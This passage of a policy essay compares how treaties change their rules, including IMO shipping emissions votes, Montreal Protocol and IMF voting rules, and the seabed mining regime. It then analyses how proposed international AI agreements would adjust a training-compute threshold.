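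For *The Continent of International Law* (2016), Koremenos drew a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty register, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. Her team coded each agreement's clauses and the problems its negotiators had faced. Where the state of the world was uncertain, states were more likely to give an agreement a limited duration, which forces them to renegotiate it or let it lapse. This supports the conjecture that uncertainty leads to flexibility, but this kind of flexibility requires states to consent again. Many agreements in the sample also have only two parties, which rules out majority voting. The coders also had to judge, often decades later, how uncertain the negotiators had been.

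Governments appear to accept deeper commitments when a treaty includes escape clauses. In *The Politics of Trade Agreement Design*, Leonardo Baccini, Andreas Dür and Manfred Elsig (2015) examined 587 trade agreements signed between 1945 and 2009 and found that deeper ones tended to contain more provisions for temporary relief.

The closest test of participation is *Is There a "Depth versus Participation" Dilemma in International Cooperation?* (2013), by Thomas Bernauer, Anna Kalbhenn, Vally Koubi and colleagues, which covers more than 200 global environmental treaties. It found that precise obligations reduced participation, monitoring and enforcement did not, and promises of assistance increased it substantially. Dispute settlement, which also gives outsiders some authority over a state, tended to go with higher participation. So governments do not avoid every loss of control. But a movable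 numerical limit is a precise obligation, the one feature that deterred states, and the study did not cover the power to change limits by majority.

Selection is a problem for all of this research. If states design treaties rationally, they will adopt majority change mainly where they expect *pL* to be small. The Montreal Protocol's universal membership is then weak evidence about a treaty whose members expect to lose votes that matter. Treaty registers also leave out failed negotiations, some of which may have collapsed because someone insisted on majority change.

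Thompson, in *Rational Design in Motion*, recommends following a single institution over time, because that holds constant much of what differs between treaties. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) allows a rough comparison. Its older treaties required two-thirds of the parties to accept an amendment explicitly. The IMO acknowledges, in an explanation quoted in Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules*, that most amendments adopted under that rule never entered into force. The agency has used tacit acceptance since 1973, and shipping states have joined its treaties anyway. According to the IMO, the air pollution annex of MARPOL, its treaty on pollution from ships, has 108 parties with over 97 percent of the world's merchant tonnage.

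Most changes to the annex have been technical, but not all have been unanimous. In July 2011 the parties adopted energy-efficiency rules for ships by 49 votes to 5. China, Brazil and Saudi Arabia were among those that voted against, and all of them stayed party to the annex.

### The shipping vote of April 2025

In 2023 the IMO's members agreed to cut shipping's greenhouse gas emissions to net zero by about 2050, and the Net-Zero Framework was the plan for doing it. According to *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?* (Zaritsky and Patrick, 2026), large ships would have to meet two clean-fuel standards that rise every year. A ship that missed the stricter standard would pay into an IMO fund, and one that missed both would pay more. The fund would reward the cleanest ships and help poorer countries. *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026) puts the expected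 revenue at $10 billion to $15 billion a year.

The IMO's environment committee had to approve a draft by simple majority and then adopt it at a later meeting by two-thirds of the annex's parties present and voting. In April 2025 the American delegation walked out of the talks and threatened "reciprocal measures" against countries that supported the plan. The committee still approved it. Riviera's *The great compromise* reports 63 votes in favour, including the EU states, China, India, Japan and Brazil, and 16 against, including Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates. About 25 states abstained, among them Pacific islands that had wanted a flat levy on all emissions. INTERTANKO, the tanker owners' association, noted in *IMO Global Net-Zero Framework (NZF) takes shape* (2025) that holding a vote at all departed from the agency's habit of consensus.

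### The fight over tacit acceptance

The committee met again from 14 to 17 October to adopt the framework. Four days earlier, three members of Trump's cabinet had warned that states supporting it could face sanctions, tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions on ships' crews, according to The Maritime Executive's *Rubio and Duffy Threaten IMO Member States Ahead of Climate Vote* (2025). Their statement, quoted in Biofuels Digest's *US threatens sanctions and port restrictions ahead of IMO carbon vote* (2025), called the plan a carbon tax on Americans "levied by an unaccountable UN organization".

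On the second day, the United States asked the committee to use explicit acceptance. Under tacit acceptance, an amendment fails if, within a set period of at least ten months, a third of the parties object or the objectors register half the world's tonnage. The committee routinely uses this procedure. For example, a resolution on engine emissions in IMO's *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on its eighty-third session* deems the change accepted on 1 September 2026 unless enough parties object first. With 108 parties, opponents without half the tonnage would need 36 formal objections to block the framework. Under explicit acceptance, supporters would need 72 formal acceptances, so 37 governments could block it by doing nothing.

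MARPOL already allows the committee to choose the explicit procedure when it adopts an amendment, though the press described this as a change to the rules. The United States argued that tacit acceptance was a tactic to "stifle debate" on an unprecedented proposal. Denmark, Canada, Kenya and others defended tacit acceptance, the usual procedure, and India called it crucial. Lloyd's List reports that the chairman found a majority for keeping it, though China, which had backed the framework the day before, seemed to lean against doing so.

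The shipowners' association BIMCO thought explicit acceptance could have made the plan unworkable. BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) points out that the draft set fixed dates based on tacit acceptance, with monitoring to start on 1 January 2028. If states had ratified slowly, some duties might have begun before the rules were in force. BIMCO also records that several governments thought a fund went beyond MARPOL's purpose, although the IMO's lawyers had advised that the parties could include one.

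The committee never voted on the acceptance procedure or the framework. Saudi Arabia called for an adjournment, and on 17 October the delegates voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year. *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net-Zero Framework*, by the engine makers' association CIMAC, lists the states that had changed position since April. China and India voted to postpone, while Japan, South Korea, Greece and Cyprus abstained.

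### The second deferral

In a submission for the committee's spring 2026 meeting, the United States repeated its demand, calling tacit acceptance "not appropriate given the magnitude of the issue", according to Shipping Telegraph's *US wants IMO to scrap Net-Zero Framework after formal submission*. The United States also wanted the framework dropped altogether. In September, 38 of the countries that spoke at technical talks supported carbon pricing and 17 opposed it, Schuler reports. Liberia, one of the largest ship registries, proposed replacing most of the fund with credits that ships could trade with each other.

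On 4 December 2026 the members postponed adoption for a second time. They left London with a three-page outline and no agreed legal text, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026). The article also cites a Financial Times report that the head of the US Federal Maritime Commission had threatened sanctions on the ships and cargo of supporting states. The committee will hold a one-day session on 8 April 2027 and a full session in October, after which the adoption meeting could resume.

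The outline is weaker than the 2025 text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the outline starts with one emissions target instead of two and leaves the numbers open. Companies that miss the target could invest in clean shipping projects, possibly at a profit, whereas the 2025 text would have made them pay. Ships would not have to comply before 2030. Tonga said the outline only delayed the major fights, and Tuvalu's foreign minister talked of going to the International Court of Justice.

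### Procedure, cost or American power?

American opposition to the framework gives only limited support to the view that majority change drives states away. The Americans attacked the procedure twice and complained of an unaccountable organisation, but the procedure was hardly their main grievance. They wanted to scrap the framework and threatened governments that supported it, regardless of the rule for its entry into force. Zaritsky and Patrick, who put the cost at only about $15 per American a year by 2030, think the US government objects above all to a tax that its Treasury neither collects nor spends. American officials also wanted the rules to favour liquefied natural gas, which the United States exports more of than any other country.

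The right to object offered less protection than it appeared to, which makes the American complaint more reasonable. Under tacit acceptance, a party that formally objects is not bound. But the framework would apply to ships regardless of their flag, and port authorities may inspect foreign vessels, so an American objection would have done little for a ship carrying American goods to Rotterdam. In the illustration's terms, opting out would have left much of *L* in place.

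Another decision from the same year is the best evidence that states had not turned against tacit acceptance itself. The October 2025 package included a proposal for stricter air pollution limits in the North-East Atlantic, which the adjournment also delayed. The committee adopted the limits in spring 2026 as an amendment to the same annex, according to DNV's *IMO MEPC 84*. BIMCO says such amendments always go through by tacit acceptance.

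Perhaps the framework was too expensive to pass under any procedure. The opposition of oil exporters and the argument over the fund both fit this explanation. But the parties have accepted costly rules before. In 2008 they agreed by tacit acceptance to cut the sulphur allowed in ships' fuel to 0.5 percent from 2020, which added billions of dollars a year to fuel bills. That rule did not create an international fund, and no great power campaigned against it.

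American pressure is the most likely explanation for what changed between April and October 2025, because the text before the delegates was essentially the same. Japan, South Korea and Greece all had much to lose from American tariffs or port fees. The explanation is less certain for China and India, which may have had their own doubts. BIMCO also thought support was already unimpressive in April. No one knows whether the framework would have won a two-thirds majority. If the 57 states that voted to adjourn had all opposed adoption, it would have failed easily, but some may only have wanted more time.

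So far the dispute has not driven members out of the annex. The United States walked out of the talks in April but later returned, because its absence had not stopped the others from approving a rule that would affect its trade. Since a majority could change the rules without its consent, it had a reason to take part, but also a reason to threaten the other voters. Requiring ratification might not have prevented the threats. A group of willing states could have made a separate treaty and applied it to every ship in their ports, and the United States would probably have threatened them too.

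## Which voting rules will great powers accept?

A state strong enough to stay out of a treaty, or to threaten the others as the United States did over shipping, will want something in exchange for giving up its right to refuse each change. Negotiators have offered such states vetoes, separate majorities for different groups, extra votes and opt-outs. China accepted a plain two-thirds vote in the World AI Cooperation Organization, but that body has little power over its members. When more is at stake, great powers have usually insisted on a veto, and they have not always joined even when offered one.

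### Counting a vote under the Montreal Protocol

Under the 1987 text of the Montreal Protocol, an adjustment needed the support of two-thirds of the parties present and voting, and those in favour had to account for at least half of all the parties' consumption of the controlled chemicals. Industrialised countries consumed most of these chemicals, so a few large ones together could block an adjustment. The rule also penalised countries that cut their consumption quickly, by reducing their weight in later votes. After industrialised countries phased out CFCs in 1996, it would have favoured countries that still used them.

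UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* keeps the two-thirds vote but replaces the consumption test with separate majorities of developing and industrialised countries, again counting only those present and voting.

Suppose all of today's parties vote on a faster phase-out. The European Union is a party but casts its members' votes instead of one of its own, so there are 197 votes, 148 from developing countries and 49 from industrialised ones. The split below is invented.

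| Test | Votes in favour | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of all parties | 145 of 197 | 132 | Passes |
| Majority of developing countries | 125 of 148 | 75 | Passes |
| Majority of industrialised countries | 20 of 49 | 25 | Fails |

The proposal fails although almost three-quarters of the parties support it. At full attendance, the requirement for a separate majority of developing countries is now redundant, because if only 74 of them voted yes, a proposal could get at most 123 votes, short of two-thirds. The requirement mattered more in 1990, when industrialised countries made up a much larger share of the parties. Today the double majority mainly protects industrialised countries.

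It protects them as a group, however, and the United States would need 24 allies to block a change. The EU's 27 members can block one by themselves. They can also provide the required majority of industrialised countries on their own, even if the United States objects. The European Community had twelve members in 1990, so its enlargement created this veto without any change to the text. China has one vote among the developing countries and would need 65 other states to vote no with it to block a change.

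Both countries accepted the rule anyway, which is the best evidence that a great power can accept not having a veto. But the parties usually decide by consensus, and American companies had substitutes to sell. China joined in 1991, a year after the London meeting had also agreed on a fund for developing countries, and the money probably mattered more to China than the voting rule did.

### The IMF's 85 percent majority

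In the International Monetary Fund, each member's quota, which broadly reflects the size of its economy, determines what it pays in and most of its votes. Ordinary decisions, including most loans, need a simple majority of the votes cast. The IMF (2016) lists the decisions that need 85 percent of the total votes, including changing quotas, selling gold and amending the charter. The United States has about 16.5 percent, so it can block these decisions because the other members together have only about 83.5 percent. The charter doesn't mention an American veto, and any other member with more than 15 percent could also block them, but none comes close.

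The IMF's original charter, as reproduced on govinfo, required four-fifths of the votes to change quotas, so a member needed more than 20 percent to block a change alone. The members later raised the requirement to 85 percent, which let the American share fall below 20 percent without ending the veto. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026), the United States chose this course, which made room for new members and reduced its financial commitment while protecting its power to block changes.

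The United States has used that power, sometimes by doing nothing. In December 2010 the IMF's governors agreed to shift votes towards countries such as China and Brazil. As the Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2014) explains, key parts of the deal needed 85 percent of the votes, so they could not take effect without the United States. Congress did not approve the deal until 2015. In 2019 the United States blocked another redistribution that most members supported, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *US blocks IMF voting rights redistribution* (2019).

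The latest delay concerns a plan that would not even reduce the American share. In December 2023 the members agreed to raise quotas by 50 percent without changing the distribution of votes. Reuters journalists Lawder and Shalal (2026) report that the Biden and Trump treasury secretaries both supported the plan, but that some Republicans in Congress thought it favoured China because it promised a later realignment. The Treasury was still seeking congressional approval in October 2026, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026).

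Under a 1945 American statute, the executive may not agree to an IMF quota change or charter amendment unless Congress authorises it. This comes close to what a sovereigntist would want from a treaty body, since the president cannot give up the American veto alone. But it leaves the other 190 members waiting for a legislature that is not accountable to them.

The United States can block decisions, but it does not control what passes. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites research by Dennis Leech, who found that the United States' power in the Fund is much greater than its share of the votes but drops steeply as the required majority rises. A high required majority also lets other groups block decisions. EU members have roughly a quarter of the votes, and the enlarged BRICS group of emerging economies, which includes China, India and Russia, has about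 17 percent. Either group could block any decision that needs 85 percent if its members voted together. BRICS finance ministers and central bankers again demanded a stronger voice in September, according to Reuters' *BRICS finance chiefs urge reform of global development financial institutions* (2026).

### The seabed conference that could bind everyone

The deep ocean floor holds lumps of rock rich in nickel, cobalt and manganese. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the seabed beyond national waters the common heritage of mankind and created the International Seabed Authority to issue mining contracts there.

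Article 155 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea provided for a conference to review the seabed mining rules fifteen years after commercial production began. The conference had to seek consensus. If it had not agreed on a system after five years, three-quarters of the parties could adopt amendments during the following twelve months. An amendment would bind all parties a year after three-quarters of them had ratified it. If the convention had 160 parties, 120 could therefore change the mining rules for the other 40.

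On 29 January 1982, President Ronald Reagan set out his conditions for supporting the convention. One was that every amendment should need the agreement of the participating states, which for the United States meant a Senate vote (Reagan Library, 1982). He also objected to other parts of the seabed regime, such as mandatory transfers of private technology. On 30 April the conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with the United States against. In July, Reagan said the seabed provisions did not meet American objectives, and he refused to sign (Reagan Library, 1982).

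The power to impose amendments, which Reagan rejected, would have been very slow to use. Even on the fastest timetable, an amendment could not have been imposed until more than twenty years after the first commercial mine opened, and nobody has opened one yet. If the clause were still in force, the conference would have no date. Reagan's objection was still reasonable, since a mining company plans decades ahead and would want to know who could change its terms.

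By July 1994, 61 states had ratified, all but one of them developing countries, according to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1994). The convention was about to enter into force without most of the countries that had the money and technology to mine. Four years of UN talks produced a separate agreement to fix this, the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994). The UN General Assembly's *101st Meeting* (1994) records that the Assembly adopted it by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions.

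The 1994 Agreement abolished the review conference's power to impose amendments, along with mandatory technology transfer. It also reserved a seat on the Authority's 36-member Council for the state with the world's largest economy when the convention entered into force on 16 November 1994, if that state wanted it. The seat therefore belongs to the United States even if China's economy becomes larger. A similar clause gives Russia a seat as the largest economy in Eastern Europe.

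The Council of the International Seabed Authority first seeks consensus. If it has to vote on a matter of substance, most decisions need a two-thirds majority, and a majority in any one of four chambers can block them. One chamber consists of four large consumers or importers of the minerals found on the seabed, another of four major investors in seabed mining, and a third of four exporters of the minerals. The fourth consists of the developing countries elected for their special interests or to represent their regions. Three of the four consumers or importers can therefore defeat a proposal that the other 33 Council members support.

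Mining applications, by contrast, go ahead if the Authority's technical commission recommends approval and the Council does not act. The Council can refuse a recommended application only by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in every chamber, which protects the applicant.

Ending the review conference did not restore each state's right to refuse amendments, though accounts of the 1994 bargain often suggest it did. Under Article 316 of the convention, an amendment that concerns only seabed mining still binds every party a year after three-quarters have ratified it. But the Council must first approve the amendment by consensus, so an American delegate could block it there. The Agreement thus gave the United States a veto in place of the right to refuse consent, but the delegate who would use it works for the president, and Reagan had asked for a vote in the Senate. A Senate committee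 tried to close this gap in 2007 by approving a draft resolution that told the executive to protect the Senate's treaty power when dealing with such amendments.

### What the concession bought

In the UN General Assembly's *100th Meeting* (1994), Australia's delegate said before the vote that the Agreement would create the conditions for universal participation. Germany, France, Japan, Russia and the United Kingdom had all joined by 1997, and participation is now close to universal, with about 170 parties to the convention. Most of the rich countries that had stayed out for twelve years joined once the seabed terms changed, so the concession was worth making even though it did not win over its main target.

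The United States signed the Agreement and was a provisional member of the Authority until November 1998. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee backed the convention in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate never voted. In 2012, 34 senators, the minimum needed to defeat the convention, declared their opposition.

Supporters of joining say that the Agreement met every American concern. UNCLOS Debate's *The 1994 Agreement explicitly dealt with and resolved concerns U.S. had* argues that the United States could block most of the Authority's substantive decisions. It could indeed block mining regulations on its own, because they need consensus in the Council. It could probably block spending too, because the finance committee also works by consensus and reserves seats for the largest contributors. To block other decisions, it would need two allies in its chamber.

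Some opponents would have refused on any terms. The Heritage Foundation's *Why Reagan Would Still Reject the Law of the Sea Treaty* quotes Reagan's diary for 29 June 1982, which records his decision not to sign "even without seabed mining provisions". If that was his real position, changing the voting rule could not have persuaded him to sign. The United States also lost little by staying out, because it treats the convention's navigation rules as customary law and relies on them anyway.

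The United States now licenses seabed mining by itself under a 1980 statute. Companies have received or applied for US rights in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the main mining area in the Pacific. The areas they have sought or received cover about half as much seabed as the international community has designated for mining there, according to Mongabay's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Now Rival ISA Licenses in Size*. Some overlap areas that the International Seabed Authority has already contracted out or reserved to benefit developing countries. A decision on the first commercial permit was due by mid-December 2026, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

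The Authority has still not finished its mining regulations, and its Council delayed them again at its July 2026 meeting, as Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reports. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026) counts more than forty governments that oppose mining for now. The consensus rule helps those that sit on the Council, although the rule's American defenders valued it as a protection for mining interests. A veto favours states that prefer the existing situation, and negotiators can misjudge which states those will be thirty years later.

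### Comparing the rules

| Rule | Protection of a large state | Speed of change | Fairness to small states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto for named states | Complete, without allies | Fast if the veto holders agree, otherwise none | Poor, since the others can bind only one another |
| Double majority | Depends on the size of its group | Fairly fast if both groups gain | Good, with equal votes inside each group |
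| Weighted votes | Complete if its share exceeds the blocking minority | Slow if the largest member hesitates | Poor, though small members can combine |
| Opt-out | Good, unless others can apply the limit to it anyway | Fast for those that accept | Equal in law, but small states feel more pressure to accept |

A veto best serves a state that cares mainly about its own protection. Weighted votes can give it the same protection less openly, and in principle they can be adjusted as economic power shifts. But the IMF's record suggests that a member with a veto will delay those adjustments. China produced 17.7 percent of the world's output in 2024 but has about 6 percent of the IMF's votes.

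An opt-out is in theory the fairest of these rules, and it is the quickest to negotiate. The Montreal Protocol uses one for lists of products containing ozone-depleting chemicals. Only parties that have not objected must ban imports of those products from countries outside the treaty. If one country refuses, the other bans stay in place. But where a large state's refusal would undo the benefit for everyone, small states would still bear the costs.

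The double majority is the most flexible rule because drafters can choose how close it comes to giving a single state a veto. An industrialised country needs 24 allies to block a change under the Montreal Protocol, whereas a member of a four-state seabed chamber needs two. In a group of two, requiring a majority in favour gives each state a veto. The wording also matters, because a two-to-two split would fail under the Montreal formula, which requires a majority in favour, but pass under the seabed formula, which requires only that no majority oppose.

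A small group of the most affected states therefore seems the best compromise if none of them insists on an individual veto. Some probably will, and one draft AI agreement gives the United States and China a veto each.

### The objection to permanent privilege

Smaller states object that such rules preserve the balance of power that existed when the treaty was signed. The rule for the seabed seat does this explicitly by naming a date. A treaty that can bind Kenya, but not the United States, without its consent also weakens sovereign equality.

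Defenders of special voting rights for great powers reply that the alternative for small states is a treaty without the great power. At the San Francisco conference in 1945, several smaller countries attacked the planned Security Council veto. The American senator Tom Connally told them they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but they would also have torn up the Charter. He then tore up his copy in front of them. The smaller countries accepted the veto, and the US Senate approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2.

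This reply assumes that the great power will join once it has its veto. The League of Nations generally required unanimity, so every member of its Council could block a decision, but the Senate still kept the United States out. The seabed bargain also failed to bring the United States in. A veto may be necessary for a great power to join, but these cases show that it is not sufficient.

Privileged states sometimes make concessions. In December 1963 the UN General Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council from eleven members to fifteen. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained, but all five permanent members ratified the change within two years. But they kept their vetoes, and no one has managed to add a permanent member since.

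Small states could bargain harder over when their concessions take effect. In 1994 they gave up the review conference permanently, whether or not the United States joined. The Agreement needed ratification by forty states to enter into force, including at least five developed countries with an early stake in seabed mining, but the United States did not have to be one of them. A future treaty could make each great power's special rights, and whatever other states surrender in exchange, take effect only when that power ratifies and expire if it leaves.

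## Moving a compute threshold in an AI agreement

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (November 2025) is the most detailed proposal yet for a compute limit that can change. It gives the United States and China a veto each, but also lets an international official change the limit and ask them afterwards.

### The threshold clause

Article IV bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. The ban on further training of existing models starts lower, at 10<sup>23</sup>. Developers have already released many models trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Nobody can recall these models, but a state can still stop large modifications to them. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a system can do, but they chose to limit computation because nobody can confidently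 predict a system's abilities before training it. They describe their numbers as best guesses.

Article III creates an Executive Council and an expert secretariat called the Coalition Technical Body. The Council at first consists of the United States and China and acts only by consensus. It appoints the secretariat's Director-General for four years and can recall them. If a change is time-sensitive and inaction "poses a security risk", the Director-General can put a new threshold into effect immediately. The change lapses after thirty days unless both countries approve it in the Council.

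The draft is unclear about how non-urgent changes take effect. Under Article III the secretariat "proposes" changes, while under Article IV it "may modify" the thresholds, subject to a veto. Article III's wording implies that a new limit needs both countries' agreement, but Article IV's implies that it stands until one of them objects, so a government could be bound by a change it failed to notice.

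The emergency power also covers the boundaries of banned research and the number of chips an owner may keep outside monitored facilities, currently the equivalent of sixteen Nvidia H100s. The chip limit has to change with the thresholds. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>. If the Director-General lowered the ban to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, those chips could reach it in about 73 days.

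### How fast a fixed limit ages

If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a fixed cap allows systems as capable as those that would have needed *g*<sup>*t*</sup> times the cap at the start. Scher and colleagues use a factor of three, which gives nine times the cap after two years.

Estimates of *g* vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six, citing a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) identified models that matched earlier ones with less computation and found yearly reductions from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but it calls this method quite unreliable. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that efficiency gains depend on the size of the run, so there may be no single rate. At 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, far below any proposed limit,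 gains may have been only twentyfold over a decade for which an earlier study estimated 22,000-fold. None of these estimates covers the models of 2026.

The table shows how many times more computation, in starting-year terms, a fixed cap would admit after each delay.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | 30 days | 1 year | 2 years | 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.06 | 2 | 4 | 64 |
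| Threefold | 1.09 | 3 | 9 | 729 |
| Sixfold | 1.16 | 6 | 36 | 46,656 |
| Tenfold | 1.21 | 10 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

The largest training runs have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a hundred times the threshold of the proposed ban. The US Senate took roughly six years to approve the Kigali Amendment. If a compute limit had to wait that long for ratification, it would by then allow systems as capable as the largest ones of the starting year, at every rate in the table except the slowest.

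A delay of one year is easier to manage, because negotiators can set the first limit lower than they think necessary. Scher and colleagues did this, choosing a limit slightly below the compute developers used for models near the state of the art in 2025.

Thirty days hardly matter if progress is steady, so the best justification for the emergency power is the possibility of a sudden jump. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. That one invention was equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate.

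If progress is steady, a treaty could include a schedule that divides the cap by three each year, which states would ratify once. If the true rate of progress turned out to be sixfold a year, the cap would be four times too high after two years, and if it were twofold, the cap would be too low by a factor of 2.25. A treaty body would then need only enough power to correct the error, which is much less than the power to choose the cap.

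However, no procedure can keep lowering the threshold indefinitely. At the threefold rate, holding capability constant means cutting the cap from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, and sixteen chips can reach the lower cap in a week. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research into more efficient training. If that ban worked, the thresholds would have to move much less. A cap on training also misses the gains developers get by using more computation when they run a finished model.

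### How an emergency change can expire

Suppose a new method cuts the computation needed tenfold, and on 1 March the Director-General responds by lowering the ban threshold from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The old threshold returns on 31 March unless both governments have approved the new one. Either government can therefore end the change without voting against it, whereas under tacit acceptance its silence would let the change take effect.

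Article III does not prevent the Director-General from issuing the same emergency change again on the thirty-first day. The change may not last even the first thirty days, because each Council member has a general veto over the secretariat's decisions, and a government could claim that this lets it cancel an emergency change within hours. On that reading, the Director-General has little independent power.

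Even an undisturbed thirty days would not protect anyone for long, because a developer could pause a run and resume it in April. The main benefit is that the two governments would have time to examine the evidence before deciding.

A separate clause limits the damage a veto can do. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing every training run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, wherever it takes place. If Beijing let the emergency limit lapse, American inspectors could still refuse each new run above 10<sup>23</sup>, including those in China. Such refusals would probably lead to retaliation. The clause also would not help if the Director-General had instead lowered the *monitoring* threshold and Beijing let that lapse, because inspectors don't see runs below the threshold.

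Drafters could also let an emergency change continue for another sixty days if either country supported it. That would give a cautious government time to persuade the other. But it would also let one rival hold back the other's industry for three months, so both might reject it.

### What American and German law would require

American agencies rarely act within thirty days. EPA took nine months to turn the 2004 methyl bromide exemptions into a rule. But agencies can skip the usual public comments when they have good cause. Congress could therefore authorise an agency to adopt an emergency threshold within days if the agency agreed with the Director-General. An American official would then make the decision, much as in the telecommunications scheme that the Supreme Court upheld in 2025.

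Congress could save those days by giving the Director-General's number automatic legal force. For up to a month, an official whom the president cannot unilaterally dismiss would set a limit for American companies. That would raise the delegation question that the court in *NRDC v. EPA* avoided. After the month, the arrangement is much easier to defend constitutionally, because no change stays in force without the American government's approval.

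Article XIV is a bigger problem for the Senate than the threshold clause. It lets the Council amend any part of the agreement, including the Council's own powers, and an amendment takes effect as soon as the Council agrees. A president's representative and a Chinese counterpart could therefore rewrite the treaty without a Senate vote. The Senate could prevent this by requiring the representative to vote no until two-thirds of senators had consented, a condition similar to the one it attached to the Chemical Weapons Convention.

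German approval looks much less likely. The act of approval would have to specify for the Bundestag what the treaty body may do, yet the draft sets no range for the thresholds and lets the secretariat's work change what counts as a dangerous AI activity. In the CETA case, the Constitutional Court relied on the German government's ability to block a committee decision, but here Germany would have no seat on the Council and therefore no vote. The Bundestag would in effect be consenting to whatever the United States and China later agreed.

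A German government could solve some of these problems by negotiating a fixed range for the threshold and a rule that any change outside it needs fresh approval. It would probably also need a vote on changes inside the range, held either by Germany or by a European representative acting with Germany's consent.

### What the two powers and everyone else give up

In theory, the vetoes remove much of the sovereignty objection for both the United States and China. Both would still have to accept the thirty days and the inspections, which would expose training code and data to a rival's officials. China has accepted foreign inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but inspectors enforcing a compute limit would enter its most valuable commercial laboratories. The Trump administration rejects international control of AI altogether, so a veto over later changes would not address its objection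 to the first limit.

The United States might also be more reluctant than China to tighten a common cap, because the country in the lead loses more from it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement gives up America's technological lead, which Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts at about seven months over China.

Other countries would have no vote on thresholds or amendments. The Council could invite some of them to its debates, and all could send recommendations, which it could ignore. They could attend a review conference every three years. In return, Scher and colleagues suggest offering them security and access to AI infrastructure, and only the Council's members would pay the regular budget.

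A state that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and then surrender or disable its larger chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. If it later appeared to be developing superintelligence, the parties could respond with sabotage or military force. A state that never joined would lose access to AI chips. Because the consequences of leaving or staying out are so severe, a state's membership is very weak evidence that it accepts the Council's later decisions.

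Scher and colleagues defend the small Council as faster and more politically realistic, and they are probably right about speed. But Baker (2024), in *International law and advanced AI*, points out that agreements among a few states lack legitimacy because AI's harms will not stay within those states' borders. He recommends opening the agreement to all countries and sharing AI's benefits with those that accept its restrictions. This would make joining more attractive but would not give new members any say over the limit.

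### Other ways to decide

An alternative version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It has the same 10<sup>24</sup> limit and thirty-day emergency power, but its fifteen-member Council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. If the Council cannot reach consensus on a threshold change within 24 hours, a simple majority of those present and voting decides. That means eight votes if all fifteen members vote, or six if only the quorum of ten attends and all of them vote.

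The United States and China could therefore both vote against a new limit and lose. Smaller countries would gain influence, but the history of great-power vetoes suggests that neither the United States nor China would accept this. The draft also requires two-thirds of the Council to approve exemptions for activities such as medical technology. Oddly, eight members could raise the limit for every developer but could not exempt a single medical project.

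Finke focuses on how to loosen a compute cap, a question that has received little attention. None of the eight treaty regimes he examined sets conditions for ending its limits once they have done their job. He proposes a five-year agreement during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the cap, subject to the parties' approval. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

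Finke rejects letting experts decide alone, since governments would see that as a loss of sovereignty and might not join. However, his solution gives a government that dislikes the cap a reason to block every proposal and wait for it to expire. Finke notes that developers who expect a limit to expire could spend the final months preparing larger runs. He would let states withdraw on four months' notice, a period based on the fastest recent construction of a large data centre. This makes continued membership better evidence of consent than it would be under Scher and colleagues' draft, which requires a year's notice.

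The European Union already has a movable compute threshold in its AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses systemic risk. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce its risks, though it may argue that the presumption is wrong. To keep up with better algorithms and hardware, the Commission can amend the threshold by a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers granted in the legislation. The European Parliament or the Council of the EU can stop the change by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three months. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to amend the threshold.

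| Arrangement | Who decides | If the decision-makers deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Director-General for thirty days, then the United States and China together | The old threshold returns |
| Book-site draft | Director-General for thirty days, then a majority of a fifteen-member Council | The old threshold returns |
| Finke | All parties, on a new organisation's proposal | The cap ends, unless the parties extend it |
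| EU AI Act | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The new threshold takes effect |

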